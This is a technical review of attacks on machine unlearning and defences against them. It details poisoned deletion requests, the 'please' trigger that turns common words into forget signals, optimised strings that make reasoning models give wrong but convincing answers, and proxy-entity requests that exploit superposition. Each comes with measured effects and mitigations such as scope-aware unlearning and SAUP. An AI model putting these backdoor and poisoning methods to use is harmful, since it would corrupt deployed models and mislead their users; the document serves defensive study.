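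Checking a model's accuracy is almost useless for detecting camouflaged poisoning, which changes the model's answer for one image that the operator has never seen. An accuracy check can also miss a general loss of security. Zhao, Qian and colleagues find in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that unlearning can make a model more vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead it, especially if its developers had trained it to resist them.

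Two further tests might help, though both are only proposals. The operator can repeat its search for poison on the trial copy. Camouflage works best on the original model, so a search done only after the first training run is done when the poison is hardest to find. The operator can also train two copies, one without the requested items and one without anything from that contributor, and compare their answers on recent user inputs. Poison among the remaining items should make the copies disagree about the target, but only if those inputs include the target or something like it. Separate training runs also disagree by chance, so reviewers would have to sort through many harmless differences.

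Fully retraining a small model for each suspicious request is feasible. Di and colleagues needed about 45 minutes for one training run on CIFAR-10. Large language models take too long to retrain for each request, so the operator could only run trials of approximate unlearning methods.

A trial delays an honest request but does not otherwise restrict it. A bad result should affect how the operator deletes the data, not whether it does so. If gradient ascent ruins the copy, the operator can retrain instead, or train further on retained data. If the deletion exposes poison, the operator can remove that too.

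### Estimating the influence of a request

An operator that cannot afford a trial can estimate its result. With the Newton step used for approximate unlearning, the predicted change in the loss on an input $x$ is

$$\Delta \ell(x) \approx \nabla \ell(x;\theta^{*})^{\top} H_r^{-1} \sum_{z \in D_f} \nabla \ell(z;\theta^{*}).$$

Zhao's attackers use this kind of calculation to find harmful deletions, and an operator could use it to recognise them by comparing the score of the requested items with the scores of random selections from the same contributor. A request to delete holiday photographs should get a fairly ordinary score, while a subset optimised to change one prediction might score higher than thousands of random ones.

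The formula requires the target input $x$, which only the attacker knows. An operator can calculate the score for inputs it cares about, such as images its filter must always block, but not for every possible input. For a large network, it would also have to approximate $H_r$. Ma and colleagues found that the condensed images were harder to unlearn than ordinary ones. They propose an alarm for items that are unusually hard to unlearn, which doesn't require knowing the target. They measured the difference, but not how often such an alarm would be wrong.

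False alarms would fall more often on people whose data is unusual. A patient with a rare disease or a speaker of a minority language may supply data that nothing else in the training set can replace, so deleting it will change the model a lot even when the request is innocent. A high influence score is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, though it can justify a closer look or a more careful unlearning method.

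### Limits on how much one contributor can supply

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that supports limiting each contributor's share of the training data. Let $F$ be the average loss over $N$ records, and suppose the operator deletes $k$ of them and retrains, which moves the optimal parameters by a distance $d$ from $\theta^{*}$ to $\theta_u$. Assume that the loss on one record changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and that $F$ rises by at least $\tfrac{M}{2}d^2$ at a distance $d$ from its minimum. Then

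$$\frac{M}{2}\,d^2 \;\le\; F(\theta_u) - F(\theta^{*}) \;\le\; \frac{k}{N}\,L\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \le \frac{2L}{M}\cdot\frac{k}{N}.$$

The second inequality holds because $\theta_u$ fits the retained records at least as well as $\theta^{*}$, so any increase in the average loss must come from the $k$ deleted ones. If no contributor supplies more than 0.1% of the data, a single contributor's withdrawal can move the parameters by at most $0.002\,L/M$. The second assumption fails for neural networks, and even a small shift in the parameters can change the predicted label of an input near a decision boundary.

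The experiments of Liu and colleagues point in the same direction, since the attack became more successful as the attacker's share of the data grew. They did not test shares below 10%, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. That much is plausible for a commercial data supplier but not for a private person. Other attacks need much less. Di's poison and camouflage samples together amounted to 1.2% of the clean data, and Ma's condensed images to 0.2%.

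An operator can limit what it accepts from each source without restricting anyone's right to deletion. Capping how much a person may delete would restrict that right, and the GDPR leaves little room for such a cap on personal data.

Fake accounts weaken any limit of this kind. An attacker could split the 600 images in Di's CIFAR-10 attack among fifty accounts, twelve images each. A limit low enough to prevent that would also block most honest contributors.

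## Screening text that a language model is asked to forget

An operator that has kept its training photographs can check whether a submitted picture matches one of them, but text is harder to check. Most requests to language models specify passages to forget, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Someone who wants a chatbot to stop discussing her may write those passages herself, as a list of facts or as questions and answers. The training data may state the same facts in different words, or may not contain them at all.

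*From Domains to Instances* (2026) points out that the operator carrying out the unlearning often lacks the full training corpus. It defines the ideal forget set as the matching training texts plus every other passage with the same information. No hash table or archive covers all of these texts, so the operator has to judge the submitted text itself.

### How common words become signals to forget

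A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Gradient ascent on a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. Every token counts equally, whether it is a name or a preposition.

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with a sentence about an invented book, "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". If each word is one token, the unlearning loss sums eleven terms. The fourth lowers the probability of "Watermelon" after "The author of", which contains no word of the title. The ninth lowers the probability of "born" after "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was". The word "author" predicts "born" at least as well as the title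 does, so nothing in training makes the model rely on the title alone. The model therefore learns to behave as if ignorant after "the author of" as well as after the book's name.

Ren and colleagues cite evidence that models unlearned by fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small dataset, learn to recognise the forgotten material as a signal rather than losing the knowledge. When the signal appears, the model responds as if it lacks the knowledge or gives a made-up answer, and the effect spreads to the rest of the prompt. If a user asks in one prompt who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon* and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail to answer either question. A retain set corrects this only partly, because its texts may not contain the same common words as the forgotten material.

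Several groups have tried giving each token its own weight $w_t$ in the sum. Setting every weight to 1 restores the usual objective, as *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) notes. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) separates names, dates, quantities and similar details from tokens that only carry sentence structure, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) similarly separates unwanted words from general ones. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) finds the tokens that matter by comparing the predictions of two assistant models. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's uncertainty, which tends to be higher for informative tokens than for structural ones.

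These methods are meant to preserve general ability, and a hostile request could probably get around some of them. Ren and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of token can be separated cleanly, and give "1988" as an ambiguous case. When a request consists of questions and answers, the loss covers only the answer and the question serves as context. Changing the weights of tokens in the answer therefore does nothing about a common word that an attacker has put in the question.

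### Turning "please" into a trigger

The attacker in Ren and colleagues' experiments writes the forget set but has no control over the unlearning algorithm. The attacker has a 33% chance of rewriting each question in the set politely, for instance by starting it with "Please tell me". In ordinary prose, the attacker puts "Then" at the start of the sentence instead. The insertions make up 2.13% of the tokens in one dataset and 1.12% in the other.

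The first dataset was TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then have it unlearn some of them. Ren and colleagues used two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral v0.3 with 7 billion, and three unlearning methods:

- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data.
- Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is a gentler form of gradient ascent that limits how far the model moves from the original.
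- The "I don't know" method trains the model to give that reply to questions about the forgotten material.

The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the correct answer the model reproduces, averaged over retained fictitious authors, real authors and world facts. The request covered 10% of the fictitious authors. The first figure in each cell is the score after an honest request, and the second is the score after the attack.

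| Model and method | Ordinary questions | Questions with "please" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 0.702 / 0.752 | 0.683 / 0.160 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.734 / 0.765 | 0.732 / 0.217 |
| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.549 / 0.574 | 0.496 / 0.164 |
| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.426 / 0.378 | 0.405 / 0.056 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.573 / 0.584 | 0.556 / 0.012 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.499 / 0.515 | 0.437 / 0.192 |

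An operator who tested only ordinary questions would have seen almost nothing wrong. The score on questions without "please" stayed within 0.05 of the score after an honest request, and on Llama it was slightly higher in every case. However, even honest unlearning lowered scores. Before any deletion, Llama scored 0.940 on ordinary questions and 0.926 on polite ones.

The damage varied considerably between runs. When the request covered 5% of the authors and the operator used gradient difference, Llama's score on polite questions averaged 0.236 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.270. NPO was less vulnerable with the smaller request, and Llama still scored 0.552. Ren and colleagues suggest that the larger request does more harm because it involves more training steps.

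LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, did not protect against the attack. With LoRA and gradient difference, the attacked Llama model scored 0.354 on the authors it was supposed to forget and only 0.093 on polite questions about everything else.

The attack was weaker on RWKU, a benchmark about real celebrities. Each run made the model unlearn one celebrity, used a second as retained data and tested the model on a third. Starting the test prompts with "Then" reduced scores by 15% to 31% on Llama and by 27% to 51% on Mistral, compared with unlearning without the attack. The models had learned about these celebrities in their original training, so the RWKU results are probably the better guide to how the attack would affect a deployed system.

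### Filtering the request or retraining afterwards

Ren and colleagues first tried a standard filter against poisoned text, which discards the passages the model predicts least well. They removed a third of the forget set, the same share the attacker had altered. Averaged over the three methods, Llama's score on polite questions was 0.336, compared with 0.180 without the filter and 0.637 after an honest request. Mistral scored 0.181, compared with 0.087 and 0.466. The filter helped a little, but most of the loss remained because "Please tell me" is natural English. The filter would also have discarded a third of an honest person's request.

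Fine-tuning the model on clean data after unlearning worked better for Llama, which recovered to 0.537, but it also brought back forgotten material. The score on the forget set rose from below 0.1 to above 0.3 on both models.

Operators have simpler options that Ren and colleagues did not test. Operators could count common words, since a request in which a third of the questions contain "please" should stand out. An attacker could respond by choosing a less conspicuous word or using several. Operators could also rewrite every submitted question in a plain standard form before unlearning. That would remove the attacker's phrasing, but every question would then share the operator's phrasing, which could become a signal to forget in the same way.

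### Scope-aware unlearning

Instead of looking for suspicious words, Ren and colleagues change what the model learns to do when it meets them. The usual objective trains the model to feign ignorance when a signal is present and to answer normally when none is. It gives no example of a prompt that contains a signal but also asks something unrelated. Scope-aware unlearning adds such examples through a third loss term:

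$$\mathcal{L}_u(\theta) + \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r,\; x_f \sim D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{train}}(y \mid x_f \oplus x;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the original unlearning objective, $\eta$ sets the strength of the new term, and $x_f \oplus x$ is a prompt from the forget set joined to one from the retain set. The target $y$ is the answer to the retain-set prompt alone. For example, the operator joins the question about the author of *Watermelon on the Moon* to the one about the Eiffel Tower and trains the model to reply "Paris". If the attacker has added "please" to the forget set, the joined prompts also contain it, and the model learns to answer despite it, even if the operator doesn't know which word the attacker chose.

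The next table shows the results under attack when the request covered 10% of the authors. Each cell gives the figure without the extra term, followed by the figure with it. A low score on the forgotten authors is good.

| Model and method | Questions with "please" | Ordinary questions | Forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 0.160 / 0.684 | 0.752 / 0.750 | 0.008 / 0.199 |
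| Llama, NPO | 0.217 / 0.734 | 0.765 / 0.763 | 0.225 / 0.256 |
| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.164 / 0.596 | 0.574 / 0.689 | 0.029 / 0.029 |
| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.056 / 0.216 | 0.378 / 0.410 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.012 / 0.198 | 0.584 / 0.438 | 0.068 / 0.007 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.192 / 0.373 | 0.515 / 0.455 | 0.027 / 0.029 |

On Llama, the defence restored scores on polite questions to at least their level after an honest request, although with gradient difference the model also retained more information about the authors it was asked to forget. On Mistral, the scores recovered much less, and with NPO the defence lowered the score on ordinary questions by about 0.15. The defence worked better on the celebrity benchmark, where both models scored roughly as well as they did after honest unlearning, or better.

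Ren and colleagues call the method lightweight because the operator builds the joined prompts from data it is already using. However, each training step processes these longer prompts, so it must take more computation than in the original method. The operator also has to choose $\eta$, which ranged from 2 to 40 in the experiments. The attacker's requests were the same with and without the defence, so the results provide little evidence about how well it works against requests designed to defeat it.

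### Accidental triggers and random noise

A model can acquire triggers even when nobody has tampered with the request. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, describe unlearning itself as an accidental backdoor attack. One family of methods works on the model's internal representation of a text, the list of numbers it computes at a given layer. For forget-set text $x_f$ and retained text $x_r$, the operator minimises a weighted sum of

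$$\lVert z_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert z_\theta(x_r) - z_{\text{ref}}(x_r) \rVert^2 .$$

The vector $u$ is random, $c$ sets its length, and $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the representation in the original model. The first term trains the model to produce meaningless numbers when its input contains words from the forget set. A backdoor has the same structure, with the forgotten words as the trigger and the random vector as the planted response.

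To measure the effect, Dang and colleagues had models unlearn hazardous material on biology and cyberattacks. They then took multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the biology forget set. The correct answer remained, and the new option should have been no harder to reject than the old one. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by an average of 23% after unlearning with three representation-based methods, and by about 43% with six methods based on output probabilities, including variants of NPO.

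Their remedy, random noise augmentation, changes only the retained part of the training. The operator adds a small random vector $\delta$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\nu$, to one layer of the original model as it processes retained text:

$$\lVert z_\theta(x_r) - (z_{\text{ref}}(x_r) + \delta) \rVert^2 .$$

The model then learns to tolerate small disturbances in its representation of ordinary text, such as those caused by a stray forgotten word. The method needs no extra passes through the model. On average, it recovered 66% of the lost accuracy for the representation-based methods and 52% for the others, but individual results ranged from 18.5% to 91.4%. Scores on eight other benchmarks mostly changed by less than a percentage point, and the largest losses were between two and three points.

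The theoretical guarantee is modest. Dang and colleagues derive an approximate probability that the treated model resists a forgotten word, meaning that the word doesn't increase its error:

$$P \approx \frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta'}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g_{\text{per}}\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right].$$

Here $\eta'$ is the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, and $g_{\text{per}}$ and $g$ are the gradients of the loss with and without the word. If the noise and the disturbance have equal variance and the two gradients have equal length, the probability is 35%. Quadrupling the noise variance raises it to 42%, but more noise can never raise it above 50%. In the experiments, too much noise reduced accuracy again.

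Dang and colleagues studied only words that appear in a prompt by accident, so they do not show whether random noise would withstand an attacker who has deliberately filled a request with "please". The evidence for scope-aware unlearning is more relevant to that case. The two remedies change different parts of training, so an operator could combine them.

### Attacking the reasoning and the answer together

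Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. If an attack changes only the answer, a reader may notice that the steps lead to a different one. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the answer is wrong and the steps support it.

No gradient can be computed directly for "wrong but convincing", so the attacker first writes an example of the desired output, with false reasoning and a false answer. The attacker then looks for a request that makes the model more likely to produce it. In a long piece of reasoning each token contributes little to the outcome, so a second term favours words that steer the argument, such as "excellent" in a review that the model should misjudge as positive. It also penalises words that lead elsewhere. If $G$ is the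 gradient that makes the malicious output more likely, the attacker can score each training record by

$$s_i = \big\langle G,\; \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^{*}) \big\rangle$$

and request deletion of the records with the highest scores. Gradient ascent on those records moves the parameters roughly in the direction of $G$.

In a stronger version, the attacker adds the same optimised string of 20 tokens to every submitted text. Chen and colleagues tested both versions on two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The operator used gradient ascent to remove 1% to 5% of the data. In one comparison at 5%, the optimised string succeeded three times as often as a random string of the same length. Deliberately selecting genuine records also worked better than selecting them at random, but less well than adding the optimised string.

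These results come from only 20 target reviews and a task with two possible answers, and another language model judged coherence. They are stronger evidence that the attack is possible than of how often it would succeed in a harder setting.

Chen and colleagues also tried a black-box version of the attack. They prepared the request on a substitute model trained on Twitter posts, then submitted it to models trained on film reviews. They report transfer scores of 0.85 and 0.94 for two pairs of models, but these are relative to the best result, not success rates. The submitted texts came from the substitute's data, so an operator able to check them against its own training set would have had grounds to refuse them.

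An operator screening text may find it easier to catch an attack that adds a string than one that uses only genuine training records. Searches that optimise tokens one at a time often produce strings that look like gibberish. A filter for unnatural text may detect these strings, but it has nothing to detect in genuine records.

Another goal in the same study was to spoil the model's reasoning while keeping its final answers correct. On a smaller model, the reasoning score fell by about 40% when the operator unlearned 2% of the data and by about 70% when it unlearned 10%. The final-answer score did not fall, so an operator that checked only final answers would miss the damage.

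### Forgetting what the model never knew

Honest requesters can also cause harm, because they can't see what a model has memorised. Someone who discovers that a chatbot can name her employer may reasonably ask it to forget her address and date of birth too, although it never learned them. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch between a request and what the model has memorised "forget-set misalignment".

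The experiment used 15 facts about each of 20 fictitious authors from TOFU, divided into three groups of five. The model had learned two of the groups, and the unlearning request covered one of them. In a second run, the request also covered the third group, which the model had never seen. The table shows the model's average probability for the correct answers before unlearning and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

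| State of the model | Known, requested | Known, not requested | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Request with known facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Request with known and unknown facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Adding the unknown facts hardly improved forgetting of the requested ones, but it greatly increased the damage to knowledge about other authors. As with the invented record in the two-weight example, the model has not learned anything that could be removed, and the gradient of an unfamiliar fact overlaps broadly with those of retained data. The extra damage was slight by another measure, the share of the correct answer that the model reproduced for other authors, which was 0.640 without the unknown facts and 0.609 with them.

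A request can also be too narrow. Facts that the model knew about a person but that nobody had asked to remove lost about as much probability as facts about unrelated authors, so forgetting some details about a person did not make the model forget the rest. If a requester omits her former address, the model may still reveal it.

Honest requests can also damage a model, so damage after a request is weak evidence of malice. Before unlearning, an operator could ask the model several times about each submitted fact and leave out those it never reproduces. This would keep honest requesters from harming the model and stop invented facts. The test is not conclusive, though, because a model may have learned a fact that simple questions fail to bring out. The operator should still delete any matching text from its stored data.

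### Building the forget set from a name

The most radical option is for the operator to accept only a name, perhaps with a short description to distinguish people who share it, and write the whole forget set itself. Operators can already do something similar for hazardous subjects. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes how a language model can generate a textbook-style forget set for a given domain.

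To make a model forget a person, *From Anchors to Supervision* builds questions from the model's own answers. The operator asks the model about the person ten times and keeps the names, works and places that appear in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the benchmark. The operator then asks about each of these in connection with the person and continues for two or three rounds. This produces a network of associations, weighted by how often the model makes them. The operator uses the network to generate questions whose answer is the person's name, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and questions about connected people in the network whom the model should remember.

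Kim and colleagues propose a similar procedure. The operator asks the model to state everything it knows about the person, splits the statements into single facts and asks about further details. The operator then turns each fact into a question and discards the questions that the model answers inconsistently. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to structure the facts, which would mean sending personal information to another company. Smaller open-weight models that an operator could run itself did almost as well.

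On the celebrity benchmark, *From Anchors to Supervision* compared its self-generated forget sets with sets built from Wikipedia. Llama 2 scored 0.678 on questions about the targets before unlearning. With the unlearning method NPO, the self-generated set lowered this to 0.330, while two Wikipedia-based sets lowered it to 0.369 and 0.640. The self-generated set also lowered the score on closely related people from 0.690 to 0.404 and accuracy on a general trivia test from 41% to 17%. The more effective Wikipedia set caused similar declines, so the trade-off seems to come largely from the unlearning method.

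Private individuals are a harder case, because a model holds less information about them and makes fewer connections. On TOFU's invented authors, gradient ascent with the self-generated set left a score of 0.450 on the forgotten material, compared with 0.071 when the operator had the benchmark's own questions. In one profile, the procedure found the author's birthplace, genre and awards but missed the gender and the parents' occupations. Kim and colleagues' procedure came closer to the benchmark's questions in its own tests, which removed more authors, but 54% of the facts in its forget sets were outside the set the model had been trained on.

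Some false statements in a forget set may do little harm. *From Anchors to Supervision* varied the share of factually correct items in a forget set from 0% to 100% and found that the results hardly changed. Facts the model never learned do cause damage, but they differ from false statements that it repeats consistently, which are already part of its behaviour. Kim and colleagues keep such false statements in the forget set because users would otherwise still see them.

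The number of queries is manageable. The celebrity benchmark took about 88 rounds of questions per person on average, or roughly 880 queries at ten per round, and the fictitious authors took about 14 rounds each.

Refusing user-written text prevents the attacks that depend on wording, including the common-word attack and the 20-token string. It also makes invented facts much harder to submit, and requesters no longer have to upload private details to have them forgotten. They can still send examples as evidence, which staff can use to identify the person and check afterwards that the model no longer reveals the information.

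An operator must still check that the requester is entitled to act for the person named. It must also distinguish between people who share a name, but using a long description to do so would let user-written text back into the process. An attacker who published false material before training may have shaped what the model associates with a name, and the operator would then copy those associations into the forget set. Generated questions also tend to share phrases such as "Which artist", which could become accidental triggers unless the operator uses a defence like scope-aware unlearning.

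The procedure suits facts about people and organisations better than other material. Kim and colleagues note that long narratives and procedural knowledge would need a different approach, so a novelist who wants a model to forget her book may still have to supply the text or point to a stored copy. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that valid requests that only name entities can still make a model forget other entities.

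## Checking what else a valid request will erase

Li and colleagues describe what they call a proxy unlearning attack, in which the request is a plain list of names. The attacker has contributed no training data, alters no file and, unlike someone who fills a request with "please", writes none of the text that the model unlearns. The operator deletes only the entities on the list, but the model also loses its knowledge of the attacker's target, an entity that the attacker could not ask to delete. The listed entities serve as proxies for that target.

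### Why deleting one entity affects another

The numbers that a language model computes for an entity at each layer define a direction in a space with several thousand dimensions. If every entity's direction were at right angles to all the others, an operator could change one entity without affecting the rest. But a space has only as many such directions as it has dimensions, and a model stores information about far more people, places and products than that. Their directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very simple networks and left open how much would carry over to real ones.

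The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Six entities in three dimensions overlap least when they lie along the six diagonals of an icosahedron, where every pair has a cosine of 0.45 or −0.45.

A single linear layer shows what this means for unlearning. Suppose the layer has weights $W$ and turns the representation $h$ of an entity into the output $Wh$. One step of gradient ascent on entity $a$, with step size $\eta$ and gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the output, gives

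$$W' = W + \eta\, g\, h_a^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W'h_b - Wh_b = \eta\,(h_a \cdot h_b)\, g$$

for any other entity $b$. If all representations have the same length, a cosine of 0.45 means that the output for $b$ moves 45% as far as the output for $a$. At a cosine of 0.9 it moves 90% as far. Several deletions that overlap with the same entity can add up.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar term for methods that edit single facts in a model. It reports overlap between the representations of different facts in every layer of every model examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most pairs of representations were nearly at right angles, and they were closer to right angles in larger models.

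The best evidence that overlap causes the damage comes from Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia. In five of them, biology articles could change only a small group of parameters for between 20% and 100% of the training steps, which separated biology from other subjects in the model's representations. They then made all six models unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the most separated models under two unlearning methods, but only about 1.3 times as much under a third. The restricted training may have changed other properties of the models, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

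Exact unlearning should avoid most of this damage, because the training data about the target remains and the retrained model learns from it again. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, use a retrained model as their reference for that reason. They prove that in linear regression, the error gradient ascent adds to each retained item grows with the square of that item's overlap with the deleted one. Li and colleagues did not test retraining.

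### Measuring the overlap

To compare two entities, Li and colleagues put both names into the same set of question templates, so that differences in wording aren't mixed with differences between the entities. They run the model on each question, read the representation at the words of the name in every layer, and average over the templates.

These raw representations all point in roughly the same direction, so nearly every pair has a high cosine. Whitening corrects this by rescaling the space so that no direction dominates. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the representations at one layer, the whitened representation and the overlap are

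$$\tilde h_e = C^{-1/2} h_e, \qquad \rho(a,b) = \frac{\tilde h_a \cdot \tilde h_b}{\lVert \tilde h_a\rVert\, \lVert \tilde h_b\rVert}.$$

Suppose four entities have representations $(10,1)$, $(10,2)$, $(10,-1)$ and $(10,-2)$. All six pairs have a cosine above 0.92, although the entities differ only in the second number. With $C = \sum h h^{\top}$, whitening divides the first number by 20 and the second by 3.16. The cosine is then 0.94 for $(10,1)$ and $(10,2)$ and for $(10,-1)$ and $(10,-2)$, but at most 0.43 for every other pair.

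Li and colleagues count two entities as superposed if their whitened cosine reaches 0.9 in at least one layer, and they record the number of layers where it does. The attacker discards candidates that match the target in only one or two layers, since the match may be a coincidence. The attacker also discards those that match in very many layers, because they tend to overlap with almost everything and deleting them would damage the whole model, not just the target. From the rest, the attacker picks those with the highest cosine.

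This measure is a shortcut, since the attacker cannot try out deletions on the operator's model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* shows that finding the most harmful set of valid deletions is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. No efficient method solves that problem in every case. The paper tests a different shortcut, based on estimates of how much each training item contributes to accuracy, and finds that it harms image classifiers clearly more than random requests do.

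It is less certain that the 0.9 threshold measures shared knowledge. In 30 matched pairs of targets and proxies, the average cosine similarity in the flagged layers was 0.9996 when the model processed the bare names, but 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, where pairs of unrelated entities scored 0.13. The overlap is real in both cases, but the very high scores seem to depend mostly on how the model processes a name on its own.

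### How much knowledge the targets lost

Li and colleagues attacked two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The attacker could ask the operator to delete up to 100,000 proxy entities from Wikidata, a public database. The targets came from three other collections, which covered general facts, medical terms and social groups. The operator unlearned the proxies by gradient ascent or by NPO, a gentler variant.

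Before and after each deletion, the researchers asked the model what an entity is, what category it belongs to and what people associate with it. They included only entities that the model could answer questions about correctly before the deletion. A larger language model graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the fall in score, with each model's figures averaged over the three collections and both unlearning methods.

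| Model | Targets, chosen proxies | Unrelated entities, chosen proxies | Targets, random request | Unrelated entities, random request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.420 | 0.097 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Qwen | 0.242 | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Both | 0.331 | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.027 |

Random requests of the same size harmed the targets about a sixth as much as the chosen proxies did. Li and colleagues matched the random requests on size but not on how thoroughly the model forgot the named entities, so weaker forgetting could explain part of the gap. In eight of the twelve settings, the targets lost more than the proxies did, even though the operator was trying to remove the proxies. The worst result was for social groups on Llama under gradient ascent, where the targets' average score fell from 0.850 to 0.281.

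The damaged model's wrong answers were often fluent. They described death as a 2008 video game, a child as a web framework and Australia as a science-fiction film. A user asking about a less familiar subject could easily believe such an answer.

More training on the forget set made the attack more damaging. In a separate test on social groups, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the targets' score by 0.066 and the proxies' by 0.033, and eight passes lowered them by 0.855 and 0.800. An operator can't protect the target by unlearning more gently, because the proxies then remain in the model too.

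A reviewer who reads the list may not see the connection. Proxies and targets shared few letter sequences, with an average overlap of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their meanings had an average similarity of 0.657, but Li and colleagues give no figure for random pairs, so it is hard to tell how related they were. Damage does depend on meaning to some extent. In *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026), Llama unlearned sets of Wikipedia passages by gradient ascent. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for the deleted passages, 3.6 for other passages on the same subject and 2.9 for passages on different subjects. Checking only closely related subjects would therefore miss much of the damage, even from honest requests.

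### What a realistic attacker could request

Reading a model's representations requires white-box access. An attacker without it can measure the overlap in a related model and hope that the same entities overlap in the operator's model. Li and colleagues used smaller and larger Qwen models to choose proxies, then submitted them to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Where the attacker chose the proxies | Fall in the targets' score, lowest to highest |
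|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | 0.145 to 0.358 |
| Qwen with 14 billion parameters | 0.148 to 0.288 |
| Qwen with 3 billion parameters | 0.090 to 0.168 |
| Random requests | 0.043 to 0.085 |

Even the small substitute worked better than random requests, and the larger one did nearly as well as direct access. However, the experiments only tested substitutes from the same family as the target model. A company that keeps its models closed may never have released a related model that an attacker could use.

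The attacker also needs the right to delete the proxies, which is a bigger obstacle at present. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a much narrower procedure than the one in the experiments. Requests concern personal information in ChatGPT's answers and normally come from that person or a representative, who may have to document their authority. Requesters must prove their identity and give reasons, and OpenAI weighs each case individually. Nobody could use this procedure to remove thousands of films, companies and games.

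Li and colleagues found proxies for 63 social groups and 273 medical terms in a pool of 10,000 entities, the smallest they tried. With 100,000 entities, the numbers rose to 86 and 1,069. On Llama, a request with one proxy per target lowered the score for social groups by 0.117, and a request with sixteen per target lowered it by 0.417. A private person who can delete only herself is therefore a minor threat, while a publisher or film studio that can withdraw thousands of works is closer to the attacker in the experiments.

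### Screening a request and repairing the damage

Honest requests can cause similar losses. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop six language models from reciting particular songs and books. In one test, of the passages Llama-3.1-8B could previously recite, it lost 28.9% of those targeted for suppression and 51.2% of those from works nobody had asked to suppress. Every automatically retrieved forget set they tried that strongly suppressed the requested works also substantially suppressed others.

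Under SAUP, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, the operator keeps a list of protected entities. Before unlearning, the operator measures the overlap between each protected entity and each name in the request, and marks for repair any protected entity that reaches the 0.9 threshold. The operator then carries out the deletion by its usual method, without refusing any request or trying to guess the requester's motives.

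Afterwards, the operator trains the model again on correct answers about the entities at risk. Training on those answers alone would also bring back the deleted entities, because the two share directions. SAUP therefore combines four aims in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}} - c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{deleted}} + d\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}.$$

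The numbers $a$ to $d$ weight the four terms of the loss. Minimising the loss lowers the model's error on the entities at risk ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}$) and on a sample of unrelated ones ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}}$), while keeping the error on the deleted entities high ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{deleted}}$). The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}$, penalises any remaining positive cosine similarity between a deleted entity and a protected one, in the layers where they overlapped and the layers next to them. It moves only the deleted entity's representation.

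The operator also corrects the direction of each step. Let $g_V$ be the gradient of the error on the entities at risk and $g_U$ that on the deleted ones. If the two point partly the same way, a step that repairs one group would revive the other, so the operator subtracts the shared part:

$$g_V' = g_V - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g_V \cdot g_U}{\lVert g_U\rVert^2}\right) g_U.$$

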